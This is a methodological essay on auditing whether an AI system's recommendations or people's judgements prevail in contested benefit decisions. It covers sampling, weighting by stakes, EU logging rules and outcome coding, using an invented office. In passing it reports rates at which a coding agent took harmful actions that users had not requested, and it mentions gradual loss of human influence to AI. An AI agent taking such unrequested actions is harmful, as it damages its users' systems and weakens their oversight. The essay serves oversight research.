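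### Choosing decisions at intake

The hypothetical housing-benefit office is small enough to sample in a single stage. During the audit it makes 10,000 decisions on claims, of which 9,500 are routine and 500 are major.

The auditors begin by listing every point at which an AI system advises or acts. Caseworkers can describe the recommendations on their screens, but they may not know about decisions that other people make. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for documenting who monitors an AI system and who can intervene. It distinguishes correcting single outputs from checking compliance with rules and contracts, and from "systemic" oversight, in which people watch results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. In the paper's radiology example, a clinician reviews what the system flags on a brain scan, a senior radiologist audits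 diagnoses, and safety officers watch for a decline in the system's performance. A list based only on the clinician's screen would omit any decision to keep using the system after its performance declined. Using the template to build a sampling frame extends it beyond its purpose of documenting oversight.

In the invented office, such a list would include the selection of claims for extra checks, which needs its own sampling frame. The figures here cover only the outcomes of claims.

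Next, the auditors divide the frame into strata, which are groups that they sample separately. They draw 400 routine and 200 major decisions, because a single lottery for 600 of the 10,000 decisions would select only about 30 major ones. Strata matter most where a few cases account for much of the activity. In Baumgartner and Leech's random sample of 137 lobbying issues, the top 5% of issues accounted for more than 45% of the lobbying and the bottom half for less than 3%. A simple lottery for 20 issues from such a population would include none of the top 5% about 36% of the time.

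The auditors have to define the strata using facts that the office knows when a claim arrives. If "major" meant any claim that later caused an argument, they could not set the inclusion probability of major claims in advance. Some routine claims will become major after the draw, for instance when a landlord starts eviction proceedings. The auditors can report such a claim with the major ones, but it must keep the inclusion probability it had as a routine claim, because that was its actual chance of selection.

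A computer then selects claims at random as they arrive. Selecting them at intake lets the caseworker record her own judgement before she sees the recommendation, and it prevents anyone from leaving out an embarrassing file later. Someone outside the office should run the draw using random numbers, because staff could predict a simpler rule, such as "every 25th claim", and change the order of the queue.

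For each claim drawn, the caseworker first writes down what she would decide, or that she is undecided. The office saves her answer under one case number with the system's first recommendation and, later, the outcome. The auditors compare her answer with the recommendation and keep the claims on which the two differ. They should also count the rest, which they need to calculate the contest rate.

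When an AI agent acts without asking, auditors could select tasks at random and, at the start of each, ask the principal what she wants done and what she would not allow. This is the nearest equivalent to sampling cases at the benefit office's intake desk. It will miss some disagreements that the benefit-office design would catch, because the principal will not foresee every choice the agent makes.

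### Why known disputes cannot serve as the frame

Newspapers, incident databases, complaint files and managers' memories are convenient sources of disputes, but a caseworker who gives way to a recommendation without comment will probably appear in none of them. Nobody can calculate how likely a dispute is to appear in these sources, and for many disputes the probability is close to zero.

Each source is also biased in its own way. Reporters prefer unusual cases, so when one large study of European Union lawmaking selected proposals by press coverage, it had a defensible way to find controversies but could not show how common they are. Incident databases collect failures that somebody noticed and reported. They may miss a bad recommendation that a caseworker stopped, and they miss one she accepted if the result looked ordinary. Claimants complain when they get too little money but seldom when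 they get too much, and they cannot see whether the caseworker disagreed with the system. Managers nominate the cases they remember or the ones that reflect well on them. The lobbyists who wanted to discuss a more interesting issue were doing something similar, probably without meaning to mislead.

These sources are still useful for checking the frame. Suppose the auditors of the invented office take 60 complaints and search their list for the decision behind each one. They find 57. The other three complaints are about letters that stopped payments automatically, which nobody had mentioned when the auditors asked where the system acts. The auditors have now found a missing decision point, but they can't tell from the complaints how often people disagree with those letters.

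### What the logs contain

An office's computer records often can't replace this work because they don't link an AI tool's output to what people did with it. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) proposes using records that an AI tool already produces to measure how far a workforce has adopted it. Its basic record shows that someone used the tool, how long the exchange was and whether the task succeeded, but not what people did with the result.

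Young proposes adding a field that records one of five outcomes: the AI system completed the work without review, a person reviewed and accepted it, a person overrode it, the system passed it to a person by design, or somebody abandoned it midway. He has specified this field but not built it. To recognize an override, software must link a later human action to an earlier AI output, and he writes that production systems often do not record that link. Each deployment would need its own rule for making it.

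He does not report how many systems lack the link, and he tested his method only on simulated workforces, so this is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement. It is plausible because a supplier's log may hold the recommendation while the office's case-management software holds the decision. If the system revises its recommendation as new documents arrive, the case number alone will not show which version the caseworker saw.

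Even a complete set of links would not show which decisions were contested, because "reviewed and accepted" covers both a caseworker who agreed from the start and one who disagreed but gave in.

Young's method requires a list of everyone with access to the tool, because people who never use it generate no records. In one of his simulated workforces of 167 people, about a third never used the tool, and an event log alone would have omitted them. The sampling frame for an audit should likewise come from the office's register of claims instead of the AI system's log. Some caseworkers may skip the recommendation on the claims where they expect to disagree with it. The log would then omit disagreements in which people got their way, and the AI win rate would be too high. If a sampled claim has no recommendation, the auditors can generate one and keep it hidden from the caseworker.

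Young's method covers only groups, partly because he thinks scoring individuals would turn the tool into surveillance and damage the trust that honest data depends on. An audit needs records of particular decisions, so it cannot fully follow his approach, but it can keep those records from managers and publish results only by stratum. Without these protections, a caseworker who fears looking indecisive may stick to her first answer.

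### The European Union's logging rules

The EU AI Act will require some of these records for "high-risk" systems, and the invented office's system would probably be one if the office were in the EU. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit. *Recital 58*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced on a Future of Life Institute website, includes housing assistance among the benefits concerned.

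The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. They must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation in use. The Article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where logs must identify the people who verified the results. It has no such list for benefit systems, and it does not mention the judgement a person makes before seeing the output.

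The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The same minimum applies to the system's provider, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the rules. If an audit began a year after the decisions, the office could already have lawfully deleted the evidence, which is another reason to copy the records as each case proceeds.

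None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which concerns regulated products. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, shows that the delay covers the whole part of the Act that contains these logging duties. According to the preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected.

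The Act may require more than its wording suggests. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs, which typically cover inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, are not enough for Article 12 where people and AI systems work together. It proposes that logs also record when authority passes between a person and a system, where a person checks the work, and who owns the final decision. Such logs would help auditors connect recommendations to outcomes. But this is one interpretation of the Article, and auditors would still have to collect prior judgements themselves because the proposed fields do not include them.

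### Correcting for unequal chances

In the invented office, the auditors sample 400 routine decisions and 200 major ones, and find that 40 of the routine decisions and 60 of the major ones were contested. The office adopted the AI preference in 32 of the contested routine decisions and 18 of the contested major ones, for an overall AI win rate of 50%.

This figure is wrong for the office as a whole because the auditors deliberately oversampled major decisions. They drew 400 of the 9,500 routine decisions (about 4.2%) and 200 of the 500 major ones (40%). To correct for this, they weight each case by the inverse of its probability of being drawn, so each routine case stands for 9,500/400 = 23.75 decisions and each major case for 500/200 = 2.5.

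| Invented housing-benefit office | Routine | Major | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the frame | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Decisions in the sample | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Contested decisions in the sample | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| AI preference adopted in the sample | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Decisions that each sampled case stands for | 23.75 | 2.5 | |
| Estimated contested decisions in the office | 950 | 150 | 1,100 |
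| Estimated AI wins in the office | 760 | 45 | 805 |

The corrected AI win rate is 805/1,100, or about 73%. The correction also lowers the contest rate, from 100 in 600 (17%) to 1,100 in 10,000 (11%).

The reason this works is simple. Write π for a decision's inclusion probability. A contested decision adds 1/π to the total if the auditors draw it, and nothing if they do not. Over many repetitions of the lottery, its average contribution is π × 1/π = 1. Every contested decision in the office therefore contributes one on average, whatever its stratum, and the total averages out at the true number of contested decisions. The same holds for the number of AI wins. Statisticians know this as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The AI win rate is the ratio of two such totals:

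AI win rate = (sum of 1/π over contested cases in which the AI preference was adopted) ÷ (sum of 1/π over all contested cases)

A ratio of two unbiased totals has a slight bias of its own, but it is small in a sample of this size.

The raw figure was wrong because major decisions make up 60% of the contests in the sample but only about 14% of those in the office. People usually get their way on major decisions but seldom on routine ones. An audit of only major decisions, which newspapers are most likely to report, would have put the AI win rate at 30%.

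Dividing by the inclusion probability corrects only for the effect of the lottery. In the 73% figure, a decision about a few pounds counts as much as one about a family's home. A stakes weight, which reflects how much a decision matters, is a separate adjustment.

### How precise the estimate is

A different random draw of 600 claims would have given a somewhat different estimate. A 95% confidence interval shows how much the draw could matter. If auditors repeated the draw many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the office's true rate.

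To calculate the interval, give each sampled decision a score d. An uncontested decision scores 0. A contested one scores 1 − 0.732 = 0.268 if the office adopted the AI preference, and −0.732 if it did not. Let N be the number of decisions in a stratum, n the number in the sample, and s² the variance of the scores in that stratum. The variance of the estimated AI win rate is then approximately

(1/1,100²) × the sum, over both strata, of N × (N − n)/n × s²

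The routine stratum has an s² of about 0.0165 and contributes about 3,557 to the sum. The major stratum, with an s² of about 0.103, contributes only 77. Dividing the total by 1,100² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, runs from about 62% to 84%, well above the raw figure of 50%.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 40 routine contests, each of which represents almost 24 decisions. If the auditors read the remaining 300 major decisions, completing all 500, the margin of error would shrink only from 10.7 points to 10.6, whereas reading 300 more routine claims would reduce it to about 8. Halving the original margin would require reading about 1,500 routine files instead of 400.

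The number of files matters less than the number of contests they contain. At this office one routine decision in ten is contested, so 400 files yield 40 contests. If the proportion were one in 100, the same work would yield about four, and the auditors could conclude almost nothing about who prevails. They could find more contests by creating a stratum for claims on which disagreement is likely, such as those where the system's probability is close to the threshold for granting. This requires the system to produce its recommendation before the auditors draw the sample, without showing it to the caseworker.

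Oversampling the major decisions made the overall figure slightly less precise. A simple random sample of 600 claims would have had a margin of error of about 10.4 points, slightly smaller than that of the stratified design, but it would have included only about nine contested major decisions. With 60, the auditors can estimate that the AI preference prevails in between 21% and 39% of major contests, compared with between 68% and 92% of routine ones. These intervals are rough because the usual approximation is less accurate with so few cases, but the gap between them is too wide to be explained by sampling chance.

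A confidence interval covers only chance error from the lottery, not errors from decision points missing from the frame or records that caseworkers failed to complete. Suppose that 20 of the 400 routine forms had come back without a prior judgement, and the auditors had counted those claims as uncontested. If all 20 were contested and the AI's preference prevailed, the corrected win rate would be 81%. If all 20 were contested and the caseworker prevailed, it would be 51%. Blank forms on 5% of the routine claims could therefore shift the result about as much as the lottery could. Caseworkers are most likely to leave forms blank on busy days, when they may also be most likely to defer to the AI. The auditors should count such claims as unknown and publish both extremes alongside the estimate.

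## Weighting decisions by their stakes

Suppose an AI system prevails over staff in 1,000 disputes about the wording of letters and loses ten about whether families keep their homes. The AI's win rate is 99%, even though people prevailed in the disputes that mattered most. If the system lost the 1,000 and won the ten, its win rate would be 1%, and auditors who counted every dispute equally would conclude that people were firmly in charge. To avoid this, auditors can give each contested decision a stakes weight, a number based on its consequences that determines how much it counts in the final score.

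Research on the US Congress shows that a finding can change direction with the importance of the cases counted. Political scientists have long asked whether Congress passes fewer laws under divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers. Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000), in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, sorted all 17,663 public laws of the period into four levels of importance. They found that divided government cut the number of landmark laws by about 30%, made no substantive difference to the number one level down, and increased the number of trivial laws. A plain count would mostly reflect the trivial laws, since only 2,282 laws, about 13%, rank above trivial in the version of these ratings that Clinton and Lapinski (2006) use in *Measuring Legislative Accomplishment, 1877–1994*.

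### Reading more major cases and counting them more

The auditors of the invented housing-benefit office oversampled major decisions, then divided by the inclusion probability to remove the effect from the score. A stakes weight does the opposite, because its purpose is to change the score. Write w for a decision's stakes weight and π for its inclusion probability:

stakes-weighted AI win rate = (sum of w/π over contested cases in which the AI preference was adopted) ÷ (sum of w/π over all contested cases)

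Suppose the auditors give each major decision a weight of 20 and each routine one a weight of 1. A major case in the sample then counts for 20 × 2.5 = 50, and a routine case for 1 × 23.75 = 23.75. The AI wins add up to 32 × 23.75 + 18 × 50 = 1,660, and all the contests add up to 40 × 23.75 + 60 × 50 = 3,950. The AI win rate is 42%, compared with 73% when every decision counts equally.

Auditors who applied the weight of 20 but forgot to divide by π would get 32%. Major decisions were 9.5 times as likely to be sampled, so each would in effect count 190 times as much as a routine one. The raw sample figure of 50% has a milder form of the same error, because it in effect gives major decisions an unchosen stakes weight of 9.5.

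Financial auditors can make both adjustments in one step with monetary-unit sampling. As PracTools' *Sample sizes for a Monetary Unit Sample in an audit* defines it, an item's chance of selection is proportional to its size in money. In effect, the auditor draws pounds at random and examines the invoice each one belongs to, so a £10,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be selected as a £100 one. Auditors can also divide the items into strata. In an example from the software company SAS, they sort travel expenses into three levels by amount, then give larger claims within each level a better chance of selection.

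If the stakes weight w is the amount of money and the sampling probability π is proportional to it, w/π is the same for every case. The stakes-weighted AI win rate is then the share of sampled contests that the AI won, and an auditor who multiplied by the amount again would count the money twice.

The method needs some changes before a benefit office can use it. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a guide for users of audit software, recommends it for accounts with few misstatements (say, fewer than 5% of items), more overstatements than understatements, and no items worth zero. The nearest equivalent to a misstatement is a contested decision, and 11% of the invented office's decisions are contested, so formulas designed for rare errors would fit badly. Refused claims are a bigger problem because the office pays nothing on them, so an auditor who sampled cases in proportion to the amount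 paid would never select one. The auditor should instead measure the size of a claim by the amount in dispute.

### How the result moves with the weight

The weight of 20 was arbitrary, and other choices give different answers.

| Weight of a major decision in the invented office | Weighted AI wins | Weighted contests | AI win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 805 | 1,100 | 73% | 62–84% |
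| 5 | 985 | 1,700 | 58% | 49–67% |
| 10 | 1,210 | 2,450 | 49% | 41–58% |
| 20 | 1,660 | 3,950 | 42% | 34–50% |
| 50 | 3,010 | 8,450 | 36% | 27–44% |
| 100 | 5,260 | 15,950 | 33% | 24–42% |

The AI system prevails in most of the weighted disagreements when the weight is below 9.5, and people do when it is higher. The top and bottom rows differ by 40 points, far more than the margin of error in any row. An audit that published only the 42% would hide its most consequential assumption, the choice of weight, so it should publish the whole table.

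The audit should also publish the AI system's win rate for each stratum, 80% for routine contests and 30% for major ones. The combined rate will fall between these two figures whatever positive weights are used, and readers who disagree with the weights in the table can calculate their own. If the AI system had won about 70% of both kinds of contest, the weights would hardly affect the combined rate.

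### Criteria for importance

Political scientists faced this problem when they had to decide which community issues to study. In *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963), Nelson Polsby proposed ranking issues by how many people the outcome affects, how many kinds of resources it distributes, how much it distributes, and how drastically it changes the existing distribution. Auditors can apply all four criteria in an office. For example, they can count the households a decision affects and compare a claimant's income before and after it.

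The criteria can conflict. A yearly increase of 2% in every payment affects thousands of people and distributes a lot of money, but it barely changes how money is divided among them. Stopping one family's benefit affects few people but changes their position completely. Polsby's list does not show which is more important. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, notes that neither Polsby nor Andrew McFarland, who suggested four further criteria, gave thresholds for separating important issues from unimportant ones. Setting a stakes weight requires even more than setting a threshold, because someone has to decide how many times more important one decision is than another.

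*Comment* (Frey, 1971) quotes a different test from Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who criticized studies like Dahl's. They considered an issue important if it challenges the predominant values or the established "rules of the game", and unimportant otherwise. By this test, a dispute about whether caseworkers may depart from the system's recommendation without a manager's signature is important even if no money depends on it that day. Polsby's criteria would probably miss it. But the test treats nearly all ordinary claims as unimportant, including those in which somebody loses a home, so it is better as an addition to Polsby's list than as a replacement.

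Another approach is to rely on informed people's judgements of what was important. David Mayhew did this in *Divided We Govern* (1991), looking for laws that were "both innovative and consequential". His first sweep used judgements from the time, including newspaper coverage of Congress, and his second used policy histories written later. He released the data as *Information on Sweeps #1 and #2, 1947-1990* (2005). With later updates, the first sweep found 216 laws and the second 197, out of roughly 16,000 or 17,000 in each case.

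Clinton and Lapinski point out that such lists really identify notable laws. A newspaper may cover a law because it is controversial, and the same law could pass with little coverage in a calmer year. In an office, loud disputes would get heavy weights for the same reason, which would bring back the visibility bias that random sampling removed.

Lists of important laws also differ. Mayhew names two for 1981, while another chronicler, Stephen Stathis, names the same two and a third on veterans' health care and training. Clinton and Lapinski therefore combined 20 sets of ratings, covering all 37,766 public statutes from 1877 to 1994, with a model from item-response theory, which examiners use to score tests. The model treats a law's importance like a candidate's ability and each rater like an exam question. Some raters mention laws readily and others rarely (one named 16 laws out of 21,741),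 so a mention from a sparing rater can be stronger evidence of importance. The model estimates each law's importance, with a standard error. A panel could rate benefit decisions in this way, but a model with one scale assumes that the raters broadly mean the same thing by importance.

Judgements made at the time and judgements made in hindsight can also lead to opposite findings. The 30% fall that Howell and colleagues found applies to laws that people considered landmarks when Congress passed them. The number of laws that only later writers called landmarks rose under divided government. Howell and colleagues prefer the ratings from the time for studying the politics of lawmaking, which seems right, since politicians could respond only to what they thought was at stake. The same reasoning favours weighting decisions by what an office knew at the time.

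### Reversibility and precedent

Two disputes over the same sum can have different consequences. If an office wrongly refuses a claimant £400 and pays it a month later, she has lost the use of the money for a month. But if her landlord evicts her during that month, the back payment does not get her home back. The weight given to a decision should therefore reflect the harm that would remain after a correction and how likely a correction is.

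Being able to undo a decision in principle may not help much. Domhoff describes New Haven's 2014 plan to remove a highway that the state had built in the 1950s at the insistence of downtown interests. The city could remove the road after nearly 60 years, but it could not bring back the neighbourhoods that the downtown coalition had destroyed.

When Anthropic compared two ways of supervising its coding tool, it had a model grade the severity of harm in coding sessions from 0 to 10, taking reversibility into account. A 0 meant a fully reversible action confined to the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for each action. Harmful actions rated 7 or higher that the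 user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions in which users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of sessions in which Anthropic's classifier approved them.

These sessions were from May and June 2026, had been flagged by Anthropic's safety pipeline, and came from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. The scale is still a useful model for an audit because it gives concrete examples for particular scores. However, the scores should not serve directly as weights. Used that way, they would make leaking a company's source code only ten-sevenths as bad as deleting some rows. The scale does not imply that ratio, and the leak may be hundreds of times worse. Anthropic avoided the problem by reporting results above a threshold and checking that the gap held at every severity level it tested. Auditors can do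 the same, and they need no weights if the finding is the same at every level, but in the invented office the finding differs between levels.

The category of an action is also a poor guide to its stakes. Anthropic notes that the same code upload can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the destination is private or public. Similarly, a change of address is trivial for most claimants but can end the entitlement of someone who has moved out of the city.

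Precedent raises the stakes of some decisions that look minor. If a ruling on one lodger becomes the guidance for 200 later claims, its weight should include its effect on those claims. The auditors then have to leave the later claims out of the count, or weight them only for what the precedent left open.

### When a few cases carry most of the weight

Heavy weights usually make an estimate less certain, because it then depends on fewer cases. At a weight of 20, major decisions account for 76% of the total in the invented office, but the auditors have read 200 of the 500, so the margin of error is only about 8 points, compared with 10.7 points without weights. In a simple random sample of 600 claims, about nine contested major decisions would have accounted for the same 76%. The margin would have been about 23 points, with an interval from 19% to 65%.

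Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, which is approximately the square of the sum of the weights (here the full w/π) divided by the sum of their squares. The simple random sample would contain about 66 contested cases but be only as informative as about 15 equally weighted ones. The 100 contested cases in the stratified sample are as informative as about 90.

Oversampling does not help with a claim that becomes major after the draw. Suppose this happens to one routine claim in the sample because the claimant's landlord moves to evict her. The claim's stakes weight rises to 20, but it keeps its original inclusion probability, so it counts for 20 × 23.75 = 475, more than nine times as much as any other major case. The AI win rate rises from 42% to 48% if the office adopted the AI's preference on that claim, and falls to 38% if the caseworker prevailed. Either way, the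 effective sample size drops from about 90 to about 49.

The auditors should keep the file in the sample, since it represents other claims that became serious but that the lottery did not select. They can publish the result with and without it. In the next audit, they could put claimants with rent arrears in a separate stratum and read more of their files.

Studies in Dahl's style are especially prone to this problem. Frey observes that reconstructing decisions takes so much time and skilled labour that researchers can usually consider very few. If a study has eight or ten cases and one carries much more weight than the rest, the score depends almost entirely on the outcome of that case.

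### Influence through many small decisions

The main objection to weighting decisions by their stakes is that an AI system may gain most of its influence through small decisions. At a weight of 100, the routine contests in the invented office make up only 6% of the total, although they help determine what thousands of people receive. Kulveit and colleagues' account of how people might lose influence also depends on steps that each look ordinary. An audit that gives such steps little weight could miss the loss of influence it was meant to detect.

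A partial answer is to group decisions that apply the same rule and weight them as one policy. Suppose that 16 of the 40 contested routine cases in the sample depend on how the system treats irregular earnings. The system takes a claimant's best month as her usual income, and the office followed it in all 16 cases, which represent 380 decisions. The same rule also decided claims on which caseworkers agreed with the system or were undecided, so it decided 3,000 routine claims in total. The auditors can remove the 380 from the count of individual contests and add one policy decision with a weight of 3,000.

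The manager is the principal for that decision because she has authority over rules. If she wanted to average earnings over a year, and the system's rule stayed in force anyway, the AI preference prevailed on the policy. With major decisions still weighted at 20, the AI win rate rises from 42% to 65% (4,280 of 6,570). If she wanted the best-month rule herself, the policy is uncontested and the rate falls to 36% (1,280 of 3,570). The rate therefore differs by 29 percentage points depending on what one manager would have decided. Grouping answers the objection, but it creates a case weighted so heavily that it can change the score substantially by itself, so the audit should report policies separately as well as in the combined figure.

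Grouping also requires an identifiable rule. An AI system might lean slightly towards refusal on every file without following any rule an auditor could write down. Auditors could still compare the average award it recommends with the average that caseworkers' prior judgements would have produced, and treat the difference as a policy that nobody adopted. They would need far more files to detect a small lean than to notice a rule applied repeatedly.

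### Who sets the weights, and when

Anyone with a view about the right weights may also have an interest in the result. In the invented office, the system's supplier might like the 33% from a weight of 100, because it makes people appear to be in control. A union worried about its members' discretion might prefer the 73%. Managers know which decisions are expensive for the office, but claimants know better what losing £15 a week is like. Auditors should therefore consult the people who could lose from the decisions as well as those who run the office.

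A panel with members from each group is the most defensible arrangement, provided the audit reports each group's results separately. Suppose the managers on the panel give major decisions a weight of 5 and the claimants' representatives give them a weight of 50. The AI system prevails 58% of the time under the managers' weight and 36% under the claimants'. Averaging the two would hide a disagreement about values by treating it as measurement error. A model could help with the rating, as one did for Anthropic, but the system under audit should not rate its own disputes, because it would then help decide how much its own losses count.

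Whoever sets the weights has to fix them before anyone knows the outcomes. Otherwise an auditor can look at the two strata and choose the weight that gives a convenient answer. Even honest raters may decide that a dispute was minor because the office settled it quickly, or serious because the losing side complained. The panel should publish its rules before the first claim is drawn, and the raters who apply them should not know which option the AI system recommended.

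The rules can allow a claim's weight to reflect new facts, such as a landlord's eviction notice, as long as they arrive before the decision. An eviction that follows a refusal should not raise the claim's weight. If it did, refused claims would gain weight for the harm refusal caused, and a system that often recommended refusal would appear to win the most important disagreements partly because its recommendations did damage. The panel can avoid this by weighting each claim for what could happen if it were granted or refused. A second rating a year later, like Mayhew's second sweep, would show which decisions turned out to matter, but the auditors should publish it beside the original weights without changing them.

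## Coding whose preference was adopted

Two people who read the file on a contested decision should agree on who prevailed, so they need a codebook, a written set of rules for assigning a code to each file. Baldwin argues that the long dispute over Dahl's study was mainly about operational definitions (the rules for deciding which observations count as influence) and had little to do with the abstract concept of power. The codebook proposed below borrows from studies of European Union lawmaking, and nobody seems to have tried it on an AI system.

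### Outcome codes and when to read the outcome

| Outcome code | Rule | Example from the invented housing-benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| AI preference adopted | The outcome matches the system's first recommendation | The caseworker would have granted a claim, the system recommended refusal, and the office refused it |
| Principal's preference adopted | The outcome matches the prior judgement | In the same dispute, the office granted the claim |
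| Compromise | The outcome lies between the two preferences or combines parts of both | The caseworker wanted to cover the full rent, the system recommended nothing, and the office paid half |
| Third option | The outcome settles the matter in some other way | The office moved the claimant to a different benefit |
| Postponed | The office has not settled the matter 60 days after the first recommendation | The office asked for more documents and is still waiting |
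| Reversed later | The office undid the outcome within six months; coders add this to the original code | The claimant won an appeal |

Coders record the outcome when it first has an effect outside the discussion, for example when the office sends a letter, stops a payment or signs a contract, or when an AI agent deletes a file or sends a message. They record it again six months later. The six-month interval is arbitrary, but it has to be the same for every case. If auditors instead checked every case in December, a claim from January would have had eleven months to be reversed and a claim from November only one.

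Only the first code counts as an AI win, but the denominator of the AI win rate includes every contested decision. A low AI win rate therefore doesn't mean people usually got their way. In the invented office's sample, the AI won 32 of the 40 contested routine decisions. If caseworkers won five of the other eight, two ended in compromise and one was postponed, then caseworkers prevailed in 12.5% of the contests, although the AI failed to win 20%. The audit should publish the share of contested decisions that received each code.

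Some cases need rules of their own:

- **Delay that suits one side.** If the system has already suspended a payment and the office has not decided what to do, the suspension is in force, so coders mark the AI preference as adopted. If the principal wanted to wait, a delay is a win for her.
- **New facts.** When a missing payslip arrives halfway through, the caseworker writes a new prior judgement before she sees the new recommendation. Coders then use the new pair.
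- **Decisions that nobody carries out.** If the office grants a claim but the payment software never pays it, coders go by what happened to the claimant.
- **Actions that someone quickly undoes.** If an agent deletes a file and a programmer restores it five minutes later, the AI preference was adopted and then reversed. Coders also note how long the reversal took.

A separate code describes how the result came about. It applies mainly to AI wins.

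| Route code | What the coder needs to find |
|---|---|
| Action without asking | The system acted before anyone could choose |
| Default setting | The recommendation took effect because nobody changed it |
| Time pressure | A note or message from the time links the choice to a deadline or a queue |
| Persuasion | The principal recorded a reason specific to the case that was not in her prior judgement |
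| Deference | The principal gave no such reason, or wrote that she was relying on the system |

When several routes apply to one decision, coders choose the highest one in the table that the evidence supports, because they can establish the top two from computer logs without judging a person's state of mind. Persuasion and deference are much harder to separate, since a caseworker can copy the system's reason into the file without thinking about it. Coders also need an "unknown" code and should use it freely.

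### Outcomes that lie on a scale

Many disputes are about amounts, and the compromise code treats an outcome close to the system's figure the same as one close to the principal's. Political scientists who study the European Union have a finer measure. In the Decision-Making in the European Union project, led by Robert Thomson, researchers interviewed officials and politicians who had taken part in negotiations over new laws. For each controversial issue, these experts placed the outcome and the positions of each government, the European Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100, with the most extreme positions at the ends. They also estimated salience, or how much each participant cared about the issue, from 0 to 100. The third version of the dataset draws on 494 interviews about 363 issues in 141 proposals (Bicchi and Arregui 2025, *Interview-based datasets for quantitative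 research on the Council of the EU*).

A participant's success can be scored as 100 minus the distance between its position and the outcome, both placed on a scale from 0 to 100. Lundgren, Bailer and colleagues, in *Bargaining success in the reform of the Eurozone*, applied this score to reforms from 2010 to 2015. One issue was whether the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had to take part in rescues by the EFSF, a fund for eurozone governments in difficulty. Finland, Germany and others insisted that it should (100), Spain and Denmark wanted to decide case by case (50), and France, Italy and others wanted no IMF involvement (0). The governments agreed on IMF involvement as a general principle, so the outcome was 100. Finland therefore scored 100, Spain 50 and France 0. Because positions on many issues cluster at two points, Lundgren and colleagues also used a yes-or-no version, in which Finland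 scored 1 and Spain and France scored 0.

Across 39 issues, the study found no clear winners or losers, and in particular no sign of the German dominance that many commentators had assumed. It suggests that large states often held extreme positions and so had to move further to reach a compromise. Part of this effect is arithmetic. If outcomes were spread evenly along the scale, a government that always stood at 50 would score 75 on average, and one that always stood at 0 would score 50, even if neither had influenced any outcome. An AI system that tends to recommend middling amounts would look successful for the same reason.

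A contest between one person and one system allows a simpler measure, the share of the gap that the outcome moved towards the system:

AI share = (outcome − prior judgement) ÷ (AI preference − prior judgement)

Suppose the invented office has overpaid a claimant. The caseworker would recover £10 a week, the system recommends £40, and the office settles on £20. The outcome is £10 above the caseworker's figure, and the two figures are £30 apart, so the AI share is one third. Distance scores for the same dispute depend on where the scale ends. If it runs from £0 to £50, the system scores 60 and the caseworker 80. If it runs from £0 to £100, the system scores 80 and the caseworker 90. The AI share is one third on either scale. An AI share below 0 or above 1 means the outcome lies outside the range between the two preferences, and coders should mark it as a third option.

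Any such score also depends on when the researchers record the positions. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004), in *Bargaining in the European Union and Shifts in Actors' Policy Positions*, recorded them just after the Commission introduced a proposal and again just before its adoption. Positions often shifted between the two recordings, and compromise and exchange explained the shifts best. Scoring by final positions would count many people who had given way as winners, so the AI share uses the prior judgement.

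In an exchange, a participant gives way on something it cares less about to gain on something it cares about more. A caseworker may accept a dozen small recommendations so that her manager will listen when she objects to a large one. To detect this, the form for prior judgements could ask her to rate each case's salience, or how much it matters to her, from 0 to 100. Suppose she scores 30 on a dispute with a salience of 90, and 100 on a dispute with a salience of 10. Her plain average is 65, but her salience-weighted average is 37. Unlike a stakes weight, salience depends on how strongly someone feels about a decision, so the AI system has no salience score.

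Lundgren and colleagues left out what would have happened if the talks had failed, partly because this was unclear for most of their issues. In an office, the result of not agreeing is usually clear, since either the claim stays unpaid or the recommendation takes effect. Coders should record which outcome is the default, because the side that prefers it can prevail just by waiting.

Thomson's project chose its proposals partly by press coverage, so its scores describe disputes that were visible at the time. The Eurozone dataset also relied on media reports to establish positions, and Bicchi and Arregui warn that this may work only in areas with heavy coverage. An audit can apply the same scales to a random sample instead.

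### The order of evidence

Coders should give priority to records with a reliable time stamp that were made before anyone knew the outcome, because nobody could have written them to fit the result. These records include the saved prior judgement, the first recommendation, emails and earlier drafts.

A time-stamped record can still be incomplete. Votes in the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate laws, are official and precisely dated. But the Council has a culture of consensus in which open disagreement is taboo, as Bicchi and Arregui explain, so opposing votes are rare and may greatly understate how often governments disagree. Records of benefit office staff clicking "accept" may likewise understate how often they disagree with an AI system.

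Interviews come second. They let researchers ask exactly what they need to know, and people may say in private what they would not reveal in a vote. But interviewers and interviewees both introduce biases, and Bicchi and Arregui note that confidence in the resulting data cannot be measured. Researchers therefore check interviews against documents and other interviews. For the Eurozone dataset, researchers examined about 5,000 documents and held only 29 interviews, after most of the reading. In *DEU IV*, the latest edition of the Thomson project, Bicchi and Arregui (2026) interviewed 119 experts on the European Parliament and also coded documents and analysed amendments.

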